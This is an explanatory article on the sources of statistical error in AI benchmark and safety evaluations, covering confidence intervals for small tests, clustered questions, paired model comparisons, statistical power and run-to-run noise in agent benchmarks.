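# Error and uncertainty in estimates of AI capability and safety

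## What an evaluation estimates, and how the estimate can be wrong

An evaluation of an AI system is a test for estimating what the system can do or how it behaves. Evaluators give the system questions or tasks, and a grader (a program, a person or another model) decides whether each output succeeded or failed. The evaluators then combine these results into a number, such as a benchmark score, the length of task the system can complete, or the rate at which it produces harmful answers. Developers use these numbers to compare models and to decide which safeguards a model needs. Each number is an estimate with several possible sources of error, which differ considerably in how much error they cause and in what would reduce it.

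Suppose a model answers each question on a 200-question test once, and the grader marks 150 answers correct, for a score of 75%. (The test and all the figures for it below are hypothetical.) *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes a benchmark result as an observation that a model, an instrument and a protocol produce together at a particular time, so the 75% reflects more than the model. The score would have no error if people only wanted to know how many answers this grader marked correct on this occasion, but almost everyone wants to know something else.

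### The target quantity

The *target quantity* is what the evaluators want to learn from the test. For the 200-question test, it could be the model's accuracy on these 200 questions, meaning the share it would get right on average over repeated runs of the test. Or it could be the model's accuracy on all questions of this kind, of which the 200 are a sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026, US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 800-3) calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*.

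The choice of questions adds error to an estimate of generalized accuracy, because another 200 questions from the same population would have given a different score. It adds no error to a measurement of benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions that were asked.

Suppose the model always gets 100 of the 200 questions right and has an even chance on each of the others. Its benchmark accuracy is 75%. A single run might score 73% or 78% by chance, but the average over many runs approaches 75%. Its generalized accuracy could still be different. If the questions it always gets right make up 45% of the population, rather than half as in the test, its generalized accuracy is 72.5%, and rerunning the same 200 questions would not reveal the difference. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary, points out that two models can also differ by more than chance in benchmark accuracy but not in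 generalized accuracy.

The wider population is usually imaginary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as random draws from an "unseen super-population". This assumption is convenient but often false, because people who write tests do not pick questions at random. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes one consequence, which is that the mix of difficulties in a benchmark may differ from the mix that evaluators care about. If a model improves mainly at a level of difficulty that few of the benchmark's questions have, its score barely changes.

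Evaluators must also decide whether they are measuring a model or a whole system. An AI agent uses tools to act over many steps, and it consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that passes the model information and carries out its actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) examined 22 agent benchmarks and estimated the reliability of their rankings, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. The same results can therefore be good evidence about which product to buy but poor evidence about which model is more capable. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) describes other quantities a leaderboard score might estimate, such as success weighed against cost.

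Some evaluations have targets other than percentages. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a fitted curve predicts that a model will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research organisation that tests leading models mainly on software tasks, keeps a running list of these estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A *decision threshold* is a value that should trigger an action, such as stronger safeguards, once a model crosses it. For instance, OpenAI decided to treat its model gpt-5-thinking as "High capability" in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

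### Standard error, intervals and coverage

*Sampling error* is the part of the error that comes from testing only some questions, tasks or runs. The *standard error* is its typical size, in the units of the estimate. When each question gets one answer, marked right or wrong, Miller gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.75 and n = 200, the standard error is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. A *95% interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, which here gives a range of 69% to 81%.

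The 95% describes the method, not this particular pair of numbers. If evaluators drew fresh sets of 200 questions again and again and built an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals ought to contain the true value. The share that in fact do so is the method's *coverage*, which can fall far below 95% when the method leaves out a source of error. (A Bayesian interval has another definition: it holds 95% of the probability that the analyst's model assigns to the possible values after seeing the data.)

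The interval from 69% to 81% applies to generalized accuracy. Miller splits the variance, which is the square of the standard error, into a part from the choice of questions and a part from run-to-run variation in the answers. For the model that always answers 100 questions correctly and has an even chance on the other 100, the choice of questions contributes a standard error of 1.8 points and run-to-run variation contributes 2.5 points. The squares of these two add up to the square of the total standard error, 3.1 points, apart from rounding. Someone interested only in benchmark accuracy can drop the 1.8, which narrows the interval to 70% to 80%. Asking each question ten times would reduce the 2.5 to 0.8 but would not change the 1.8.

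In published results, the choice of tasks can add more uncertainty than the variation between reruns. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports results for seven models, each run five times on each of 100 programming tasks. The intervals were ±3.3 to ±5.5 points, depending on the model, when they allowed for the choice of tasks, but only ±0.4 to ±1.9 when they allowed only for reruns of the same tasks. Toptal, the company that produced the benchmark, picked the final tasks for their difficulty to current models, so even the wider intervals apply only to tasks picked in the same way.

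Analysts use the *bootstrap* when an estimate has no simple formula for its standard error. The engineering blog of the job-search company Indeed (2026) describes the procedure. The analyst draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst keeps every run of each chosen question, recomputes the score, and repeats the process many times. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recomputed scores. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an ordinary average, but a time horizon is not an ordinary average. In a January note, METR (2026) put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a bootstrap interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

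### The parts of the total error

The total error is the estimate minus the target quantity. Suppose the target is success in real use. One can then imagine correcting the reported number one step at a time: test every question of the kind instead of 200, run each of them endlessly instead of once, mark every answer perfectly, replace any fitted curve with the true relationship, give the model the best available prompts and tools, and finally swap the test tasks for real work. Each correction moves the number up or down by some amount, and the amounts add up to the total error:

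total error = choice of questions + run-to-run variation + grading + fitted model + elicitation + gap between test and real use

*Elicitation* here means the prompting, tools, computing budget and training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. A term is omitted when it isn't relevant to the target. For example, the term for the choice of questions is omitted when the target is benchmark accuracy.

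| Part of the error | Do more questions of the same kind shrink it? | Do more runs of the same questions shrink it? | What else reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Yes | No | A more representative selection |
| Run-to-run variation | Yes | Yes | |
| Grading | Only the random slips | Only slips that vary between runs | Checks against careful human marking |
| Fitted model | No | No | A curve closer to the true relationship |
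| Elicitation | No | No | Better prompts and tools, a larger budget |
| Gap between test and real use | No | No | Tasks closer to real work |

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) divides grading error into the average error a grader makes on an answer and the fluctuation around that average when an AI judge marks the same answer again. Fluctuations tend to cancel over many answers, but a consistent bias does not. The paper also tested a program that accepts an answer only if it matches the reference text exactly. The program rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones, which would put accuracy on those 141 answers at 48% when the true figure was 82%.

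The fitted-model term is zero for a plain percentage, which requires no fitted curve, but it matters for time horizons. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) fitted several reasonable curves to the same results. For recent AI models, these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of these changes stayed within METR's intervals, but mainly because the intervals are so wide. Adding more tasks of the lengths already in the suite would narrow the intervals without making the curve more correct.

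Poor elicitation usually makes a capability estimate too low. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the result is a lower bound. Running more tasks at the small budget would only have measured the low figure more precisely. Similarly, Hardy and colleagues conclude that, with the few scaffolds in their data, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10.

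The gap between test and real use is the hardest part to quantify. METR describes its own tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. The gap may be larger for safety tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a chain of proxies between what a benchmark measures, such as how often a model refuses requests, and the harm people suffer, and observes that benchmark designers may assume the chain holds without justifying it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives the example of a toxic language test that contains no coded hate speech, which yields precise but incomplete estimates.

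### What a usual error bar leaves out

Sampling error comes from the choice of questions, run-to-run variation and a grader's random mistakes. A grader's consistent tendency to score too high or too low causes *systematic error*, or *bias*, as does weak elicitation. Bias pushes the estimate in the same direction every time and does not shrink with more data. *Approximation error* comes from replacing the true quantity or relationship with something simpler, such as a fitted curve or a tidy test task that stands in for real work. It also persists with more data, but analysts can sometimes gauge it by trying a different curve or task and seeing how much the estimate changes.

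The usual error bar shows only sampling error, and sometimes only the part that comes from variation between runs. Suppose the model in the 200-question test answers 80% of such questions correctly, but the grader wrongly rejects one correct answer in sixteen. Scores will then average 75%. With 200 questions, the standard error is 3.1 points, and the 95% interval contains the true 80% only about two times in three. With 2,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.0 point, and the interval contains 80% less than one time in a thousand. The typical total error, which combines bias and sampling error, falls only from 5.9 points to 5.1. Whether evaluators can ignore a bias therefore depends on its size relative to the other errors and on the decision at hand.

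Messing found a milder form of this in real data. He had AI judges score 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Intervals from one judge and one prompt wording had reasonable coverage at 100 matches, but coverage had dropped to 78% by 2,000 matches. Messing's "true value" was the average over three AI judges and five wordings, so the shortfall reflects only differences among those judges and wordings. Any error that all three judges share would be additional.

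## The interval around one benchmark score

A benchmark score contains sampling error even if the grader makes no mistakes and the test questions match real use perfectly. The usual error bar can misstate this error, because the standard formula gives absurd results for some small tests and intervals that are far too narrow when the questions are related to one another.

### Deriving the standard error

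Take a model that answers 160 of 200 questions correctly. (This example and the others without a named source are hypothetical.) Give each answer a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the model's accuracy on all questions of this kind. A single score lies 1 − p above p with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance, the average squared distance from p, is

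p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the questions are independent draws, the variances of their scores add, so the number of correct answers out of n has variance np(1 − p). The benchmark score is that number divided by n, so its variance is np(1 − p)/n² = p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this variance, √(p(1 − p)/n).

Nobody knows p, so evaluators use the observed score instead. For a score of 160 out of 200, the estimated standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores closely follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The 95% interval is therefore 80% plus or minus 5.5 points, or 74.5% to 85.5%.

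This version of the formula works only for scores of 0 or 1. For partial credit, Miller replaces p(1 − p) with the variance of the scores, Σ(s − s̄)²/(n − 1), where s̄ is their average. He points out that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used p(1 − p) for partial-credit scores too. That tends to make intervals too wide, because partial-credit scores vary less than all-or-nothing scores with the same average.

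### Perfect scores and small tests

Suppose a model answers all 30 questions of a small test correctly. The formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 30 questions are too few to rule out mistakes. The bootstrap gives the same interval, since every set redrawn from 30 correct answers is also perfect. With 29 of 30 correct, the simple interval runs from 90% to 103%.

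Much of the trouble comes from using the observed score to work out the standard error. The *Wilson interval* avoids this. It contains every accuracy p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error worked out from p itself. For 30 of 30, the lower end solves 1 − p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/30), which gives 88.6%. In general, with an observed score p̂ and z = 1.96, the two ends are

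(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* drops the bell curve as well and uses exact probabilities. Its lower end is the accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of scoring this well or better. A model with accuracy p gets all 30 questions right with probability p³⁰, which is 2.5% when p is 88.4%, so the lower end for a perfect score is 88.4%. The interval is guaranteed to contain the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy is, but it usually does so more often, so it is wider than necessary.

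A Bayesian analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which accuracies are plausible before the test. With a uniform prior, every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Updating this prior on the test results gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number correct) and 1 + (number wrong). For 30 correct answers out of 30, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from 88.8% to 99.9%.

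To measure coverage, researchers need to know the true accuracy, so they use simulated tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They then built intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. They repeated this with five random seeds, and the results barely changed.

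On tests with 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and even less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely, even with 10,000 resamples per dataset. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the intended coverage at every test size.

The design favours the Bayesian method, because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. This guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage when averaged over that distribution. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried true accuracies concentrated around 17%, 50% and 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide, and so too cautious, on the smallest tests, but the excess width shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

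An average over all accuracies also hides how badly the simple interval does near the ends of the scale. For any particular true accuracy, the coverage follows from binomial probabilities:

| True accuracy | Questions | Expected wrong answers | Coverage of simple 95% interval | Coverage of Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 96% | 96% |
| 95% | 30 | 1.5 | 78% | 94% |
| 95% | 200 | 10 | 93% | 97% |
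| 80% | 200 | 40 | 94% | 96% |

A model with a true accuracy of 95% has a 21% chance of answering all 30 questions correctly. When it does, the simple interval has zero width and excludes the true accuracy. At a true accuracy of 50%, the same formula works well on 30 questions. The expected number of answers of the rarer kind, right or wrong, is therefore a better guide to whether the formula will work than the number of questions alone.

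For a single score on a small test, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the uniform-prior Bayesian interval, either of which takes a few lines of code. They decline to name a size above which the simple formula becomes safe, though in the paper's full title they advise against using it below "a few hundred" questions. They also advise treating the parts of a large benchmark separately. FrontierMath, for example, has about 300 hard mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

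Their advice also applies to scores that are not averages, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. In simulations, bootstrap intervals were again too narrow, while intervals from a Bayesian method had close to their intended coverage. In the Bayesian method, the analyst draws many plausible sets of rates for the four possible outcomes (true and false positives, true and false negatives) and computes the F1 score for each set.

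A zero-width interval has also appeared in a published evaluation. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 programming tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. Researchers reviewed 15 submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. The original chart showed an interval of [0, 0], presumably for this result. A day later METR replaced the chart with a more detailed one and acknowledged that the interval was wrong.

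For 0 of 15, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 20% and the Clopper-Pearson interval from 0% to 22%. If one submission in six were ready to merge, 15 failures in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. The [0, 0] interval would rule that out. METR's main conclusion, that passing the tests overstates how much of the agent's work is usable, doesn't depend on the mistake. It rests on four of the 15 submissions, which passed the tests and still needed more work. (A safety test in which a model never misbehaves raises the same difficulty about zeros.)

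Even the interval from 0% to 20% depends on treating the 15 submissions as independent draws from a wider population of tasks. Fifteen of the original 18 tasks came from one of the two projects. Both projects have very high standards for documentation and code quality, so work that fails there might be acceptable elsewhere.

### Related questions

Reading tests often ask several questions about the same passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get several of them wrong, so five questions about one passage give less information than five questions about five passages.

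Suppose the 200-question test has 40 passages with five questions each, and scores on any two questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of a passage's total score is the sum of five variances and 20 covariances, one for each ordered pair of different questions. Each covariance is half the variance of a single score, so the total is 5 + 20 × 0.5 = 15 times that variance, compared with 5 times if the questions were independent.

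The variance of the whole score is thus three times as large, and the standard error is √3 (about 1.7) times as large. For 160 of 200 correct, the standard error rises from 2.8 points to 4.9, and the interval widens from ±5.5 points to ±9.6. The 200 questions give about the same precision as 67 independent ones. With m questions per passage and a correlation of r between them, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r).

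Evaluators don't need to know the correlation in advance, because Miller gives a formula that captures it from the scores:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the simple standard error, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster, such as questions about the same passage. A product is positive when both scores are above the average or both are below it. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products tend to cancel, leaving the simple standard error. If scores within each cluster are perfectly correlated, the cluster counts as one observation.

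Miller computed both standard errors, in percentage points, for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, and MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
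| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

On DROP, a 95% interval from the simple formula would contain the true value only about 48% of the time, because the 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. Adjusting for clustering hardly matters on RACE-H, partly because it has only three or four questions per passage, compared with about 16 for DROP. The correlation between scores on questions about the same passage also differs. If every passage in a benchmark had the same number of questions, the ratios of clustered to simple standard errors would imply correlations of roughly 0.5 for DROP and 0.1 for RACE-H. Such figures are hard to guess from a description of the benchmark, so it makes sense to compute the clustered standard error whenever questions come in groups.

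The clustered formula still applies the central limit theorem, now to clusters, so it needs many of them. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated data in which each cluster had its own accuracy, scattered around the model's overall accuracy. On small tests, both the simple and the clustered intervals had coverage below the intended level. Only a Bayesian method that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size. That method had an advantage because it assumed the same kind of scatter that the simulation used, and real passages may not follow that pattern.

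### Several answers to the same question

Repeated answers to a question also form a cluster. If an evaluator asked 200 questions ten times each, the simple formula with n = 2,000 would give too small a standard error, because there are still only 200 questions. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question first, then computing the standard error from the 200 averages.

*Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives a formula for what the repetition achieves. Let μ be the average accuracy, σ² the variance of the model's chance of success from one question to another, n the number of questions and k the number of answers to each. Then

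variance of the score = (μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n

The first term is the variance from run to run, and the second is the variance from the choice of questions. When each question is asked once (k = 1), the σ² terms cancel and leave μ(1 − μ)/n, the square of the simple standard error. Evaluators can then use the simple formula without knowing how the variance divides between the two terms.

The split determines how many times it is worth repeating each question. In an example from Miller, the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two reduce the variance by a third, four by a half, and six by five ninths. No number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds.

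If the model gives its answer as a single token, evaluators can instead use the probability it assigns to the correct answer, which eliminates run-to-run variation. Miller advises against reducing this variation by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the lower temperature.

He gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero the model always picks the likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. Run-to-run variation disappears, but σ² triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance then equals that of a single answer per question at the original temperature, and repeating questions can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also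 introduce bias. If the probabilities instead run evenly from 1/3 to 1, average accuracy rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero.

### Fitting a model to the questions

These formulas all treat each AI model's results in isolation. Keller and colleagues instead applied a *generalized linear mixed model* to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages).

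In a simple version of this approach, the analyst gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and sets the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), equal to ability minus difficulty. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates its spread from the data. Generalized accuracy is the model's average probability of a correct answer over the whole distribution of difficulties, which includes questions nobody has written.

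On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar scores but intervals of different widths. For generalized accuracy, NIST reports that the simple intervals were valid but the widest, those that used several runs per question were narrower, and those from the mixed model were the narrowest. For benchmark accuracy, the simple intervals still included uncertainty from the choice of questions. This made them much wider than necessary, so an evaluator who uses them can easily miss a real difference.

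The mixed model is more precise because it makes more assumptions. NIST claims an advantage for the model only when it is well specified, and notes that fitting it provides some ways to check this. For example, if half the questions on a test were trivial and the other half nearly impossible, the model's bell curve would describe their difficulties badly, and its narrow interval could be wrong.

The mixed model also splits the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency between runs on the same question. Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show why this is useful. A set of the tested models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. They were more consistent from run to run on the table questions, but their performance varied more from one table question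 to the next.

The two tasks would have the same standard error if they had equally many questions and one answer per question. Asking each question repeatedly would reduce that error more on "Formal Fallacies". If run-to-run variation made up three quarters of the variance there and one quarter on the table task, ten answers per question would reduce the standard error by 43% on "Formal Fallacies" but by only 12% on the table task, where the evaluators would do better to write more questions.

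The estimated difficulties can also expose problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, they were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

### Sharing information between groups

The UK AI Security Institute has developed a Bayesian version of this approach. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) arrange results in levels, with repeated answers inside questions, questions inside subdomains and subdomains inside domains. Their models use *partial pooling*, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average of similar groups, more strongly when the group has few results. The researchers recommend the framework especially for expensive agent tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

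Their first example, however, has plenty of data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The framework gave 95% intervals of 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. The conventional error bars, which Luettgau and colleagues describe as much narrower and potentially misleading, show only one standard error on each side. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 to get 95% intervals gives 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, so with this much data the framework changes almost nothing for either domain.

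A plain average over all the answers gives an overall score of about 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to span both. Much of the disagreement comes from estimating different quantities. Someone who wants the equally weighted average of these two domains can compute it directly, with a simple interval of about ±1.4 points. The wide interval is appropriate for estimating how the AI model would do across many domains, because the sample contains only two.

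Partial pooling could help most when samples are small, which is also when the prior matters most. The prior in this example implies that domains will typically differ by only a few percentage points, but the observed gap was 37 points. With thousands of answers, the data easily outweighed the prior. With ten questions per domain, the prior would have pulled the two estimates close together and hidden most of the gap. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior before fitting the model, to check whether the simulated results look reasonable.

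In another example, they tested several models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. A statistical model that gave each task its own chance of success fitted these results better than one that didn't. When results are this consistent, ten attempts at a task provide little more information than one, and treating them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2.

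### Choosing a method

| Method | What it assumes | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | Independent questions, and enough right and wrong answers for the bell curve to fit | Hundreds of unrelated questions, with a score well away from 0% and 100% |
| Wilson interval | Independent questions, each marked right or wrong | Tests of any size, including perfect scores |
| Clopper-Pearson interval | The same as Wilson, but without the bell curve | Cases where coverage must not fall below 95% |
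| Bayesian interval with a uniform prior | Independent questions, with every accuracy equally likely beforehand | Small tests |
| Clustered standard error | Independent clusters, and a good number of them | Shared passages, translations and repeated answers |
| Generalized linear mixed model | The right form for abilities and difficulties | Many models and several runs on the same questions |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | The right structure, with reasonable priors at each level | Many groups with few results in each |

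Luettgau and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that conventional methods need 20 to 30 results per group. That is too lenient for scores near 0% or 100%. When a model with 95% accuracy answers 30 questions, the simple interval contains its true accuracy only 78% of the time. Requiring a few dozen right answers and a few dozen wrong ones would be safer. A result of 160 out of 200 meets that standard, and its Wilson interval, 73.9% to 85.0%, differs from the simple one by only about half a point at each end.

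For a test of this size, related questions are a larger risk than the choice of small-sample formula, so evaluators should first check how the questions were grouped. If the 200 questions come from 40 passages, with a correlation of 0.5 between questions on the same passage, the simple interval is about four points too short on each side. So is the Wilson interval, which also assumes independence. Comparing two models on the same questions requires a different standard error, because their scores tend to rise and fall together.

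## Comparing two models

Readers often compare two benchmark scores by checking whether their 95% intervals overlap. If the intervals don't overlap, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If they do, the check is inconclusive, because the same data may still show that one model is clearly better.

Suppose model A answers 815 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 785 of the same 1,000. The simple interval runs from 79.1% to 83.9% for A and from 76.0% to 81.0% for B, so the intervals overlap by about two points. An analyst needs an interval around the 3-point difference to decide whether A is better.

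### The standard error of a difference

Let a be the amount by which A's score on a question lies above or below A's average, and let b be the same for B. The difference between the models on that question then lies a − b from its own average. Since (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab, averaging over questions gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance is the correlation r between the two models' scores, multiplied by both standard deviations. Dividing by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the version that Miller recommends:

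standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

With accuracies near 80% and 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of 1.26 points. If the two results are treated as independent (r = 0), the 3-point gap has a standard error of 1.8 points and an interval from −0.5 to 6.5. If the results correlate at 0.6, the standard error is 1.1 points and the interval runs from 0.8 to 5.2. Only this *paired* analysis gives an interval that excludes zero. In this example, a gap has to reach 5.0 points before the two scores' separate intervals stop overlapping, 3.5 points before the unpaired interval for the gap excludes zero, and 2.2 points before the paired interval does.

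The correlation arises because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. With r = 0.6, both models answer about 735 questions correctly and both fail about 135. Only A is right on 80, and only B is right on 50. The 870 questions that both get right or both get wrong are no evidence of which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 130 would be as likely to favour B as A, and a split at least as uneven as 80 to 50 would happen only about 1% of the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that this calculation, called a *sign test*, gives nearly the same answer as the variance formula and the bootstrap.

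Wang also measured paired errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models of similar accuracy was about the same as the standard error of one model's score, which implies a correlation near 0.5. Readers can therefore estimate the error in the difference from two published scores alone, provided both models answered the same questions once each. The rule fails on multiple-choice tests where the models are close to guessing, because their results are then nearly independent. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness. He doesn't adjust for related questions, for which Miller gives a clustered version of the paired formula.

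### Which shared errors cancel

Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes any error that changes both scores by the same amount. If 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have faulty answer keys, and both models lose a mark on all 20, each score falls by 2 percentage points and a 3-point gap between them stays the same.

A benchmark's flaw does not fully cancel out in a comparison of two models if it hides real differences between them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken. If every model failed every broken task, a 10-point gap on the sound tasks would appear as a 7-point gap on the whole benchmark.

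A flaw that affects only one model doesn't cancel out in the comparison. Suppose that on 20 questions the grader accepts only the answer format A uses, and B answered 16 of them correctly in another format. Marking those 16 answers correct would raise B's score from 78.5% to 80.1% and cut the gap to 1.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The paired analysis can't detect this problem, and its narrower interval can make the false part of the gap look more convincing.

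Testing two models under identical conditions doesn't guarantee that their errors cancel. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a statistical task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Some models begin by installing several large software packages. Under a tight memory limit, the installation crashes before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models code the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit, so the same limit lowers only some models' scores.

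### How small a difference a test can detect

A test's *power* is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. In the first example, the paired analysis would detect a true 3-point advantage about 76% of the time, compared with 39% for an analysis that ignored the correlation.

Evaluators can calculate power before they run a test. By the usual standard, an observed difference counts as clear if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a true difference to pass that bar 80% of the time, it must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 standard errors in all. Miller solves this for the number of questions:

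n = 2.8² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the evaluators want to detect, and ω² is the variance across questions of the gap between the two models' chances of success. The σ² terms are each model's average run-to-run variance, and K is the number of answers a model gives to each question.

In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and there is no run-to-run variance. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 969 questions. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 8,700, because n is inversely proportional to the square of δ. If each model also had a run-to-run variance of 1/6 and answered each question once, detecting the 3-point difference would take four times as many questions, about 3,900.

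When the number of questions is fixed, the same formula gives the smallest detectable difference. For 198 questions with those variances, Miller calculates that this is about 13 points with one answer per question and about 7.5 with ten. More answers could not lower it below 6.6.

Many popular benchmarks are this small. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to reach statistical significance in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Either pairing the results or averaging over many answers per problem lowers this minimum to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. A true difference would have to be about 1.4 times as large as these minimums to give an 80% chance of detecting it.

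Counting wins across benchmarks can mislead because it ignores whether each difference is statistically clear. In a hypothetical example from Miller, one model beats another by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics problems but loses by about 3 points on each of two smaller tests, and only the 2.5-point win is statistically clear.

### Noise between runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's score varies across repeated runs of the same test. They tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, using two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They did ten complete runs of each of the 12 combinations, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points.

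Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Small differences in rounding and in how the hardware groups requests can still change a token, and an agent's later steps build on its earlier ones. In one case, two runs at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens and then phrased the next step differently. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

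Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that if an agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, evaluators need about nine runs of each agent to detect a 2-point difference reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. These figures account only for noise between runs, not for uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

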